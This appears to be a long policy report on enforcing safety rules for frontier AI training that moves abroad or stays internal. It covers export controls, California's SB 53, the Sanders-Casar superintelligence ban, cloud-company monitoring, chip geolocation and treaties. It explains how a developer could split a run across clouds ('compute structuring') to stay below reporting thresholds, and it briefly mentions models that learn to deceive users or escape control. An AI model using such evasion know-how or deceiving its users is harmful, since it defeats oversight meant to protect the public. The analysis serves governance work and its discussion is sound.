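The US federal government once had a rule that applied during training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies had to report their training activities, their measures to protect the weights, and the results of safety tests.

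In September 2024 the department proposed that companies file these reports quarterly and include any large run planned for the next six months. The draft rule applied to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. The company in the example would therefore have had to report its Malaysian run before starting it, though the rule would not have let the government stop the run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

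Federal policy now focuses on release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government has since acted as if it had one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

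The Anthropic episode shows that Washington can act very quickly against a model without a new statute. But both interventions concerned models that companies were offering to customers. A company with no release planned has no date from which to count back 30 days. Export controls govern transfers of goods, software and technology to other countries or to foreigners, so they are poorly suited to regulating how a company trains. They might apply if the company sent controlled technology to Malaysia for the training run, but that would depend on what it sent, not on whether the model was safe. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it had any provision for internal models.

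The federal government may also weaken SB 53, the one law that clearly covers the example. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, but Congress could override SB 53, which expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress did so without replacing it, the company would not have to report on its model to anyone.

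### Why internal use matters

Legislators could reasonably regulate released models first, because far more people use them, and customers and researchers can find their faults. A model that never leaves the company might seem little different from a laboratory experiment.

That comparison worked better when companies held a model back for a few weeks of testing, but they now use their models to build the next ones. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, but it suggests that a model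 can have large effects before any customer sees it.

A developer can also keep a model internal for commercial reasons. If a model is worth more doing research for the company than as a product, the company gives up little by not selling it, and it avoids the EU's duties as a side effect.

The company doesn't need to train abroad to avoid most of these laws. If it had run the same training in Texas, the EU's and South Korea's laws still wouldn't apply, and California's still would. For safety rules, whether a company keeps a model private currently matters much more than where the data centre is.

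The UK adds no duties. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the government elected in 2024 had promised to address the most advanced AI development but had not yet done so.

### A ban on development itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would regulate development directly. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It still shows what a training-stage rule with real force could look like.

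The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), this means a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by including systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

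The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

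The bill's pause would apply at 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold the EU uses to determine which developers must notify the Commission and manage risks. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so the pause would also apply to models well behind the most advanced ones.

A separate part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The ban on deployment would cover internal use. The six characteristics include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive people, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

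Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' press release claims that today's models have two of the listed abilities, hacking into computers and automating research to build smarter AI. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true but does not answer the objection about the most capable ones.

A ban based on abilities is also hard to follow in practice, because a developer often cannot tell before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. It may find out that it has built a prohibited system only when it tests the model. The recklessness standard helps a little, because a company that expected the result and went ahead could hardly claim to be surprised. A compute threshold is cruder, but a company can check before training starts whether the run will exceed it.

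The bill would treat the company in the example very differently from how any existing law does. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations is 30 times the pause threshold, and keeping the model private would not be a defence if the model showed one of the listed traits.

Training in Malaysia might still offer some protection. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and a general phrase such as "no person" is not usually enough. The ban on possession and deployment would make that protection much less useful. The company could perhaps complete the run abroad, but its staff could not lawfully bring a prohibited model's weights to San Francisco, and a court might treat logging in from there to use the model as deployment in the United States. The company would have to move its researchers abroad as well to benefit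 from training there.

The bill would pose little threat to a company with no American staff or customers. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a UK bill also seeks a ban.

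Congress may take up a narrower version first. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican support. Such a bill would deal directly with internal use, because a company can have a model improve its successor without releasing either. It would also need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that, according to Reason, the September bill uses only once and never defines.

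## How could a regulator find out where and how a model was trained?

The company that supplied the chips will usually have records of where a developer trained a model and roughly how much computing the run took. Those records show little about the training data and almost nothing about safety testing, so a regulator mostly depends on the developer's own documents and staff for both.

Take the company from the last section, which trained a model in Malaysia with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and lets only its own engineers use it. Customers and outside researchers cannot examine a model they have never seen. A regulator who suspected that the run had taken place could look for these kinds of evidence:

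| Evidence | Place | Scale | Data | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract and bills | Yes, if they name the cloud region | Upper limit | No | No |
| Power, network and chip readings | Yes, for the site measured | Good estimate | No | No |
| EU training-data summary | No | Amount of data only | Main sources | No |
| EU model documentation | Not required | Yes, as the developer reports it | Type and origin | Tests the developer reports |
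| Court disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | If relevant to the case |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Often | Often | Yes |
| Satellite images | Yes, for the building | Capacity only | No | No |
| Signal-delay tests on chips | Approximately | No | No | No |

### What a cloud contract records

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has submitted partly redacted contracts with two large AI developers to the US securities regulator. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, requires OpenAI to identify itself accurately and confirm that it is not on an American sanctions list. Separate order forms set the number and type of chips OpenAI reserves, but the filing omits these forms and the contract treats their terms as confidential.

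The published text of the OpenAI contract does not give the locations of the data centres, and the liability caps, several notice periods and the names of subcontractors are redacted. Another CoreWeave filing, about a loan, cites an order form, but its date and the customer's name are redacted. New York law governs the OpenAI contract, but this does not indicate where the chips are, because companies can choose New York law for a data centre anywhere.

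Public announcements add a little information. CoreWeave (2025) said that the OpenAI deal was worth up to $11.9 billion and would provide computing to train and run models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that the chips Anthropic rented from CoreWeave in April 2026 were Nvidia chips in American data centres, but the companies withheld the precise financial terms. Neither announcement links a particular model to a particular site.

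A regulator with the power to demand documents could get the order forms and, more usefully, the bills. In the Getty case, the AWS bills pointed to American cloud regions.

The OpenAI contract also limits what CoreWeave may find out for itself. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to check OpenAI's data for material subject to legal requirements. It may keep statistics on its own service, such as how much capacity is in use, but only if nobody could work out OpenAI's confidential information from them. CoreWeave might breach the contract if it analysed those statistics to discover what OpenAI was training. The published text gives it no right to audit OpenAI. If OpenAI used the chips unlawfully, CoreWeave could make OpenAI cover certain resulting claims but could not end the contract for that reason.

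Meta accepted more oversight in its 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, which lets CoreWeave monitor how Meta uses the service and collect metadata. Meta promised not to use the service to infringe anyone's intellectual property, and CoreWeave can end the contract over a serious breach that Meta fails to fix. In theory, CoreWeave could do so because Meta had trained a model on pirated books, but it would lose a very large customer to protect other people's copyright.

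Both contracts let CoreWeave suspend the service or hand over information when the authorities compel it to. If the demand comes from a regulator, OpenAI's contract requires that the regulator have authority over CoreWeave. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives safety reports under SB 53, has no obvious authority over a cloud company, so the office would probably need a subpoena or a court order.

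### What the cloud company can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined whether cloud companies could help governments enforce AI rules. Drawing on interviews and published privacy policies, they found that these companies already collect:

- the customer's name, billing address, payment details and IP addresses
- the type and number of chips, and the hours of use
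- power consumption and network traffic between machines
- in some cases, how hard each chip is working.

A customer can hardly fake the number of chip-hours on its bill, even if it gives a false address or pays through a shell company. But cloud companies do not normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they cannot tell whether the data includes pirated books, what the model is for or whether anyone has tested it.

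Cloud providers can often tell when a customer is training a large model, because tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchanging a lot of data with each other and very little with the internet. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that distinguishes training from other work using readings such as power, temperature and chip utilisation. The software was right 98.2% of the time, but its accuracy on the hardest disguised jobs ranged from 43% to 87%.

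Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, so their results may not hold for a cluster of 100,000. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A regulator might have only electricity meter readings for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a building with one large training run and many smaller ones, and compares it with the same building when a finished model is running in place of the large run. Power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm during training, but the smaller runs have similar rhythms, which can be mistaken for the large run's.

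### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. In a large training run, Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or roughly 40% of its peak speed. The calculation for 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, is:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

A developer with 10,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would need either ten times as many chips or more than nine months.

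| Size of run | Chip-hours | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 289 days | 29 days |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 208 million | 868 days | 87 days |

A regulator can use the same arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation from its bill. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 29 days with 16-bit arithmetic. They could perform twice as many with 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but which some developers have used for large runs, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The customer's largest training run may have been much smaller than the limit, because the customer could have used the chips that month for ten small experiments or for answering users' questions.

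Estimates of useful speed vary a good deal. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. That is nearly twice the figure in the table, and their assumption that chips reach 34% of peak speed explains only part of the difference. So a regulator who sees a bill for 50 million chip-hours can't be sure that the developer stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but has good reason to ask for the utilisation readings.

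### Splitting a run between cloud companies

Suppose the company in the example rents 25,000 H100s from each of four cloud companies for 87 days. Each cloud company sees 52 million chip-hours, or about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but the whole run is three times the threshold. Researchers call splitting a run this way compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a cash deposit into small amounts so that the bank does not report it.

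The developer could also use the four cloud companies in turn, sending the half-trained weights from one to the next as a file. Using them all at once is harder because the chips in a training run normally exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods need these exchanges less often, which makes it much more feasible to split a run between sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). These models are still far smaller than the largest ones, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020. Google trained one of its Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, but it owned both the data centres and the fast network between them.

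In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could catch developers who do this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less optimistic. A cloud company might notice a customer sending large amounts of data to unfamiliar addresses, but it would struggle to tell what was happening without information from its competitors.

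That is probably the main obstacle, since competitors have little reason to share their customer lists and contracts like OpenAI's forbid it. A government could collect the figures and add them up itself, but it would have to ask for reports well below the legal threshold, or each of the four companies in the example would have nothing to report. Heim and colleagues also suggest measuring how fast a customer is using computing power, because the rate can show that the customer is on course for a very large run before the total does.

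### Making cloud companies report their customers

The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in January 2024. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity. They would also have had to tell the department when they knew, or knew it was highly likely, that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks.

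Each report would have identified the customer and given information about the training run, according to JD Supra. Cloud companies would have certified their identity checks every year, and Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* notes that the department could have assessed whether they were complying.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) names Executive Orders 13984 and 14110 as the basis for the proposal. President Trump revoked Order 14110, the source of the AI reporting duty, in January 2025. Order 13984, from his first term, could still support the customer identification half of the proposal.

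Even a final rule would have missed the run in Malaysia, because the developer is American and the rule concerned foreign customers.

The November 2026 export rule also indirectly requires data-centre operators to know where each large customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to reassess their customer checks. But the rule targets only customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and it applies whether they are training a model or running one.

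Heim and colleagues would go further and treat cloud companies rather like banks, which must know their customers and report suspicious payments. Any customer, foreign or domestic, that rented enough chips for a very large run would declare what it planned to do. The cloud company would compare the declaration with its own readings and investigate any mismatch. It could also refuse to supply the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

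Critics of the 2024 proposal, including a telecommunications committee that advises the US president, said it would threaten privacy, make American cloud companies less competitive and do little to stop hackers. The privacy objection is a good one against a rule that covers everybody who rents a server from abroad, but it is much weaker if the rule covers only the largest customers. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Few customers spend that much, and checking who they are would add very little to the cost.

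Competitiveness is a more serious problem for the narrower rule. If only American cloud companies had to report, a developer that wanted secrecy could rent from a foreign one. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs other countries to join.

The proposal also works badly for companies that own their data centres. Google and Meta run many of their own chips, so there is often no separate supplier to report on them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that such companies could monitor their own use and keep the same records. These records would be useful in a later investigation, but they would not be independent.

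A separate cloud company isn't always independent of its customers either. As part of the 2025 deal, OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave's stock. A cloud company would need strong legal protection or fear of penalties to report a customer that was also a shareholder.

### Checking the building and the chips

A regulator can look for large data centres in satellite images without anyone's cooperation. If each H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts. The substations and cooling equipment for a site that size are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images with building permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of large data centres.

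An image can show when a building went up and roughly how much power it could use, but not who is renting the chips or whether they are training a model. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. The 10,000 chips needed to perform 10^25 FLOP in a month use only 14 megawatts and could sit in a building that serves hundreds of other customers.

Another method is to locate the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted server could send a message to a chip and time the reply, which the chip signs with a unique digital key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the message spent at most one millisecond travelling each way, so the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away but cannot make the signal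 travel faster.

The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a certain server, but it is poor at identifying which country the chip is in when a border is close. For example, a server in Singapore could not reliably distinguish a chip there from one in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining measurements from several servers, and using satellite signals for chips near a border.

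Chipmakers could add the timing test to existing chips through a software update. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The bill is meant to catch smugglers. To use the results in a case about training, a regulator would also need the cloud company's records of who was using the chips at the time.

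### What developers have to disclose

A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the AI Act requires the documentation to include the computing power used, the training time, the type and origin of the data, and the known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also describe its safety evaluations and their results. The annex doesn't require the developer to disclose where it trained the model.

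The AI Office can check these figures against one another. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would use around 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, on the same assumption about power. If a developer reported that much electricity but only a tenth of the computing, the AI Office should ask what the rest of the electricity was used for. It can fine a developer for supplying false information.

The public summary of training data is less detailed and does not list individual works, so a novelist usually cannot tell from it whether the developer copied her book. The company with the internal model does not have to give the AI Office either document.

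Courts can obtain much more. When newspapers sued OpenAI, the company let their lawyers and experts search its training data on machines it had set up for them. A court can also order a developer to produce contracts, bills and internal messages, and can question its engineers under oath. But somebody has to bring a case first, and the case can take years, as Getty's failed attempt to prove training in the UK did. Much of what the parties disclose may also stay confidential.

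Whistleblowers can be faster, and they may be the only way to learn about a training run that nobody outside the company suspects. An engineer would know which data centre the company used, and might know that managers had overruled the safety team. The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, so the engineer who keeps the Malaysian cluster running may not qualify.

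### Proving that a safety test took place

A regulator can't use power readings or cloud bills to check a developer's claim that it tested a model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues discuss a possible technical check. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that can produce a signed record of the program they ran. A developer might use this record to prove that it ran a particular test and got a particular result, or that it left a certain dataset out of the training, without showing anyone the weights.

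Nobody had fully validated these methods in ordinary commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. A signed record would also prove only that the test ran. A regulator would have to examine the test itself to find out whether it was demanding, and would need managers' messages or a witness to find out whether managers acted on the result.

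## Could safety requirements on training runs be enforced if training can move?

A government can enforce safety requirements on training done abroad, including in rented data centres, if the developer has its headquarters, its staff or a large share of its customers in that government's territory. Enforcement is much harder against a foreign developer that sells nothing in that territory or gives its model weights away.

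### The sceptical argument

Some people doubt that rules on training can work at all. Wang and colleagues observe that models cross borders trivially, and they cite Yew and others, who expect companies to exploit the geographical limits of the EU's AI Act. The argument runs:

1. Countries have different rules on training, and many have none.
2. Moving a training run costs a developer less than complying with a strict rule.
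3. The countries where the developer sells its model cannot act on training done abroad, or will not.
4. Developers will therefore avoid training-stage rules by training elsewhere.

The first premise is true, but developers currently have little to escape. Even California mainly requires them to write safety plans, follow those plans and report. A law as strict as the Sanders and Casar bill would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

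Whether moving costs less than complying depends on the rule. Suppose a company rents 100,000 H100s at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $416 million. If a regulator makes the company leave the chips idle for a month during a review of its plans, the delay costs another $146 million, and a rival may get ahead. A company might well go abroad to avoid that delay, but it would be unlikely to move just to avoid writing a safety plan.

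Developers seem to move training abroad when staying would stop a run or seriously weaken it. Chinese companies did so when export controls cut them off from chips they could not replace. No developer is publicly known to have moved a run to escape copyright law, under which developers can usually buy a licence or fight the case later. This pattern is a problem for supporters of strict safety rules, because a rule that can halt a dangerous run also gives developers the most reason to leave.

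The third premise is about half right. Germany has some power over Suno, which wants German customers, but European regulators have collected nothing from Clearview, which has none. The charge that governments *will not* act is harder to answer. The EU does not appear to have fined anyone over foreign training, despite Recital 106, and the United States let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad for four years, while several generations of models came out, before it restricted the practice.

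The argument also holds only if the rule is limited to training inside the country, a premise its supporters tend to leave out. Copyright law is limited in this way because it is territorial. A safety law doesn't have to be, since a state may regulate what its own companies do abroad, and California's SB 53 does not mention where a run takes place. A developer would have to move the company itself, not just rent servers abroad, to escape a law that covers companies wherever they train.

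### How safety differs from copyright

Courts can often remedy copyright infringement after it happens. Anthropic paid about $3,000 per pirated book in its settlement, years after it had downloaded the books. But payment can't recover stolen model weights, and it can't undo a company losing control of a model or an insider using one to do serious harm. A regulator has to prevent these events, all of which could happen before the company sells anything.

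Evasion by a few developers can also matter more for safety rules than for copyright rules. If one developer in ten trains offshore to avoid paying authors, the other nine still pay. For a safety rule, the effect of the same evasion rate depends on the danger. If ten companies have poor security, a rule that fixes nine of them leaves thieves one target instead of ten, so it is still mostly effective. If the danger is that somebody will build a system nobody can control, the rule offers little protection when even one company evades it.

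But safety regulators have a big advantage, because the largest training runs, unlike copying a photograph, require huge numbers of chips and a great deal of power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can track those resources to find out which companies are scaling up. There are also few companies to watch. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of American developers of the most advanced systems at between five and ten.

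That advantage may shrink. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, gives better answers when it uses more computing power per question, so its abilities depend on more than the size of the training run. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, the Californian bill vetoed that month. If small runs can produce dangerous models, the sceptical argument becomes much stronger, because a small run can take place almost anywhere.

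### The case for regulating only release and use

Wang and colleagues would generally regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. The same model can write children's stories, legal documents and software, and each use carries different risks. Existing laws cover many of these uses. The developer often cannot foresee how a model will be used, and telephone makers are not usually liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

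In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2023) also separates learning from deployment. He would set safety objectives for autonomous systems and fairness objectives for systems that allocate things like jobs or loans. He describes learning as a "harvest of knowledge", and at that stage he is mainly concerned with liability for data mining, copyright and personal data.

Rules on use are attractive because they can apply wherever the developer trained the model. A bank in Manchester, for example, is using a model in the UK even if the training took place abroad. Rättzén considers a similar change for copyright, from regulating training data to regulating what models produce, if countries cannot regulate foreign training without infringing other countries' sovereignty.

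Wang and colleagues also warn that companies evade rules that target specific techniques. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law was written for. An AI developer could similarly evade a compute threshold by finding a method that needs less computing but is no safer.

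Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use come too late for some of the worst risks. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users usually won't be able to tell, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules on use can also burden far more people than rules on training. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required many businesses to write risk plans for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. On their reading, even advertising a job on social media could have triggered this requirement. That criticism of the bill is fair, but a better-drafted law could exclude job advertisements.

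The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, when three conditions hold: other rules are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The theft of a dangerous unreleased model seems to meet the first two conditions, since nobody has yet used the model in a way that a regulator could restrict. A legislature could also treat a company's internal use of a model like any other use.

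The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely serious harm is before a model's release. Someone who thinks it very unlikely can reasonably do without training-stage rules, and then it hardly matters where developers train.

### Closing the market

The European Parliament wants to bar models from sale if their developers did not observe EU copyright law, and a government could do the same for safety. For example, it could bar a model unless the developer had protected the weights from theft throughout training. This would work best against a company that expects to earn a lot in that market. The company would know the condition before it started training, so it would have a reason to comply even though the regulator could act only afterward.

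A market-access condition has no effect on a company that never planned to sell in that market. It does little about weights released for free download, because a regulator could order websites in its own country to remove the file, but people could still get it from websites elsewhere. If a thief has already copied the weights, barring the developer from selling the model punishes the developer without making anyone safer.

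### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models, much as the United States regulates banks. In their example, the rules would cover anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. This threshold would still work if training moved abroad, because it would include spending in any country.

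A spending threshold also avoids some difficult arguments about counting FLOP. For instance, if a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, a law with a FLOP threshold would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. American states could set different rules, so a model could be covered in one state but not in the next.

Rules on companies can deal with dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm or a poorly vetted employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that such rules could cover every model a company develops, including those it keeps for itself.

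*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) sets out the weaknesses of rules on companies. They are hard to apply to open-weight models and to development spread across many organisations. They may protect established companies from competition if they take the form of licences, and compliance can become box-ticking. A developer might also train through a foreign subsidiary, so the law would need to cover any run that a company pays for or directs. Moving its headquarters abroad would let a company escape the rules more fully, but it would have to persuade its researchers to move too.

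All this depends on the home government. The US directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those employed by American companies. Anthropic suspended access for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lawfare notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

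The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that the export regulations were "a strained fit". Just Security, a site on law and national security, called the order's breadth unprecedented. R Street, a free-market think tank, objected that the government had imposed the mandatory preclearance that its own executive order ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary scheme provided.

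Although the directive concerned finished models, it is good evidence that a home government can stop a large developer when it wants to, but much weaker evidence that the government will do so predictably. ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", and a company can't design a year of training around unwritten criteria.

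### Controlling the chips

Chip controls take effect before training, which is when safety rules most need to apply. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule covers American chips even inside foreign-made equipment. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

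None of these controls depends on whether a developer trains safely. The limit on remote access depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it restricts Chinese companies equally, however careful they are. But the United States could attach safety conditions to its export licences. It now requires a licence for many chip exports to Malaysia, and could make approval conditional on the data centre refusing very large training runs by developers with no safety plan. It would not need to send inspectors to Malaysia, but it would need some way to check that the operator complied.

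Few other governments could do this, because the leverage comes from American chips. Smuggling weakens that leverage, and better Chinese chips would too. US policy also changes quickly. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the treatment of some exports to China, and ten months later the agency was tightening the rules on remote access. Host countries may not want a safety regime that the US government can rewrite that often.

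### Duties on cloud companies

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to check their largest customers and report very large training runs. The proposal works best when an American company owns the foreign data centre, because the company has to obey American law abroad too, for example in Malaysia. The proposal could cover much of the world's AI computing power, since five American companies hold most of it.

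The checks would miss developers that rent from foreign suppliers or own their data centres. Even from a complete report, a government would learn only that somebody was training a very large model. It would still need a separate rule, and power over the developer, to act.

### Agreement between states

If every country with enough chips adopted the same rule, developers would have nowhere to go. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a serious threat to human survival. They want a halt, possibly for decades, rather than safer training. Their treaty would:

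- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities
- restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing.

The limit on chips helps enforce the ban, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP if each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The approval rule is much easier to break, because the same 16 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and reach twenty times that in a year.

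The limits are also very strict. The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above that limit.

Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A less ambitious agreement could work with fewer countries. The United States and China have about 82% of the computing power added since 2022, so if both required developers to secure their weights during training, the requirement would cover most large runs.

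Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Verification may also get harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it could be very difficult to build methods that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

The political will does not exist yet, as Scher and colleagues also concede. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement covers training.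 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global AI regulation during the same visit.

Park favours a looser arrangement in which national safety institutes test models against shared standards and accept each other's results. Governments could agree to this much more easily. But it would mostly involve testing models, so it would not by itself stop anyone from training carelessly.

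### Four cases

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each method could work if the relevant governments chose to use it.

| | US company trains in Singapore, sells worldwide | Company uses its model only internally | Foreign developer gives weights away | Company rents chips in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Well | Not at all | Poorly | Well, if it sells there |
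| Rules on the company | Well | Well, in its home country | Only in its home country | Only in its home country |
| Chip supply | Well, with new licence conditions | Well, with new licence conditions | Partly, if it needs American chips | Well, for American chips |
| Cloud duties | Partly, if it rents | Partly, if it rents | Partly, if it rents | Partly |
| Agreement between states | Well, if Singapore joins | Partly, with inspections | Well, if its home country joins | Well, if the host country joins |

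#### A US company trains in Singapore and sells worldwide

A large Californian developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Singapore would avoid almost no safety requirements. SB 53 would apply once the run began, and the EU's duties would apply because the company intends to sell the model in the EU. The US government would probably know about the chips, because the exporter has to report sending them to Singapore.

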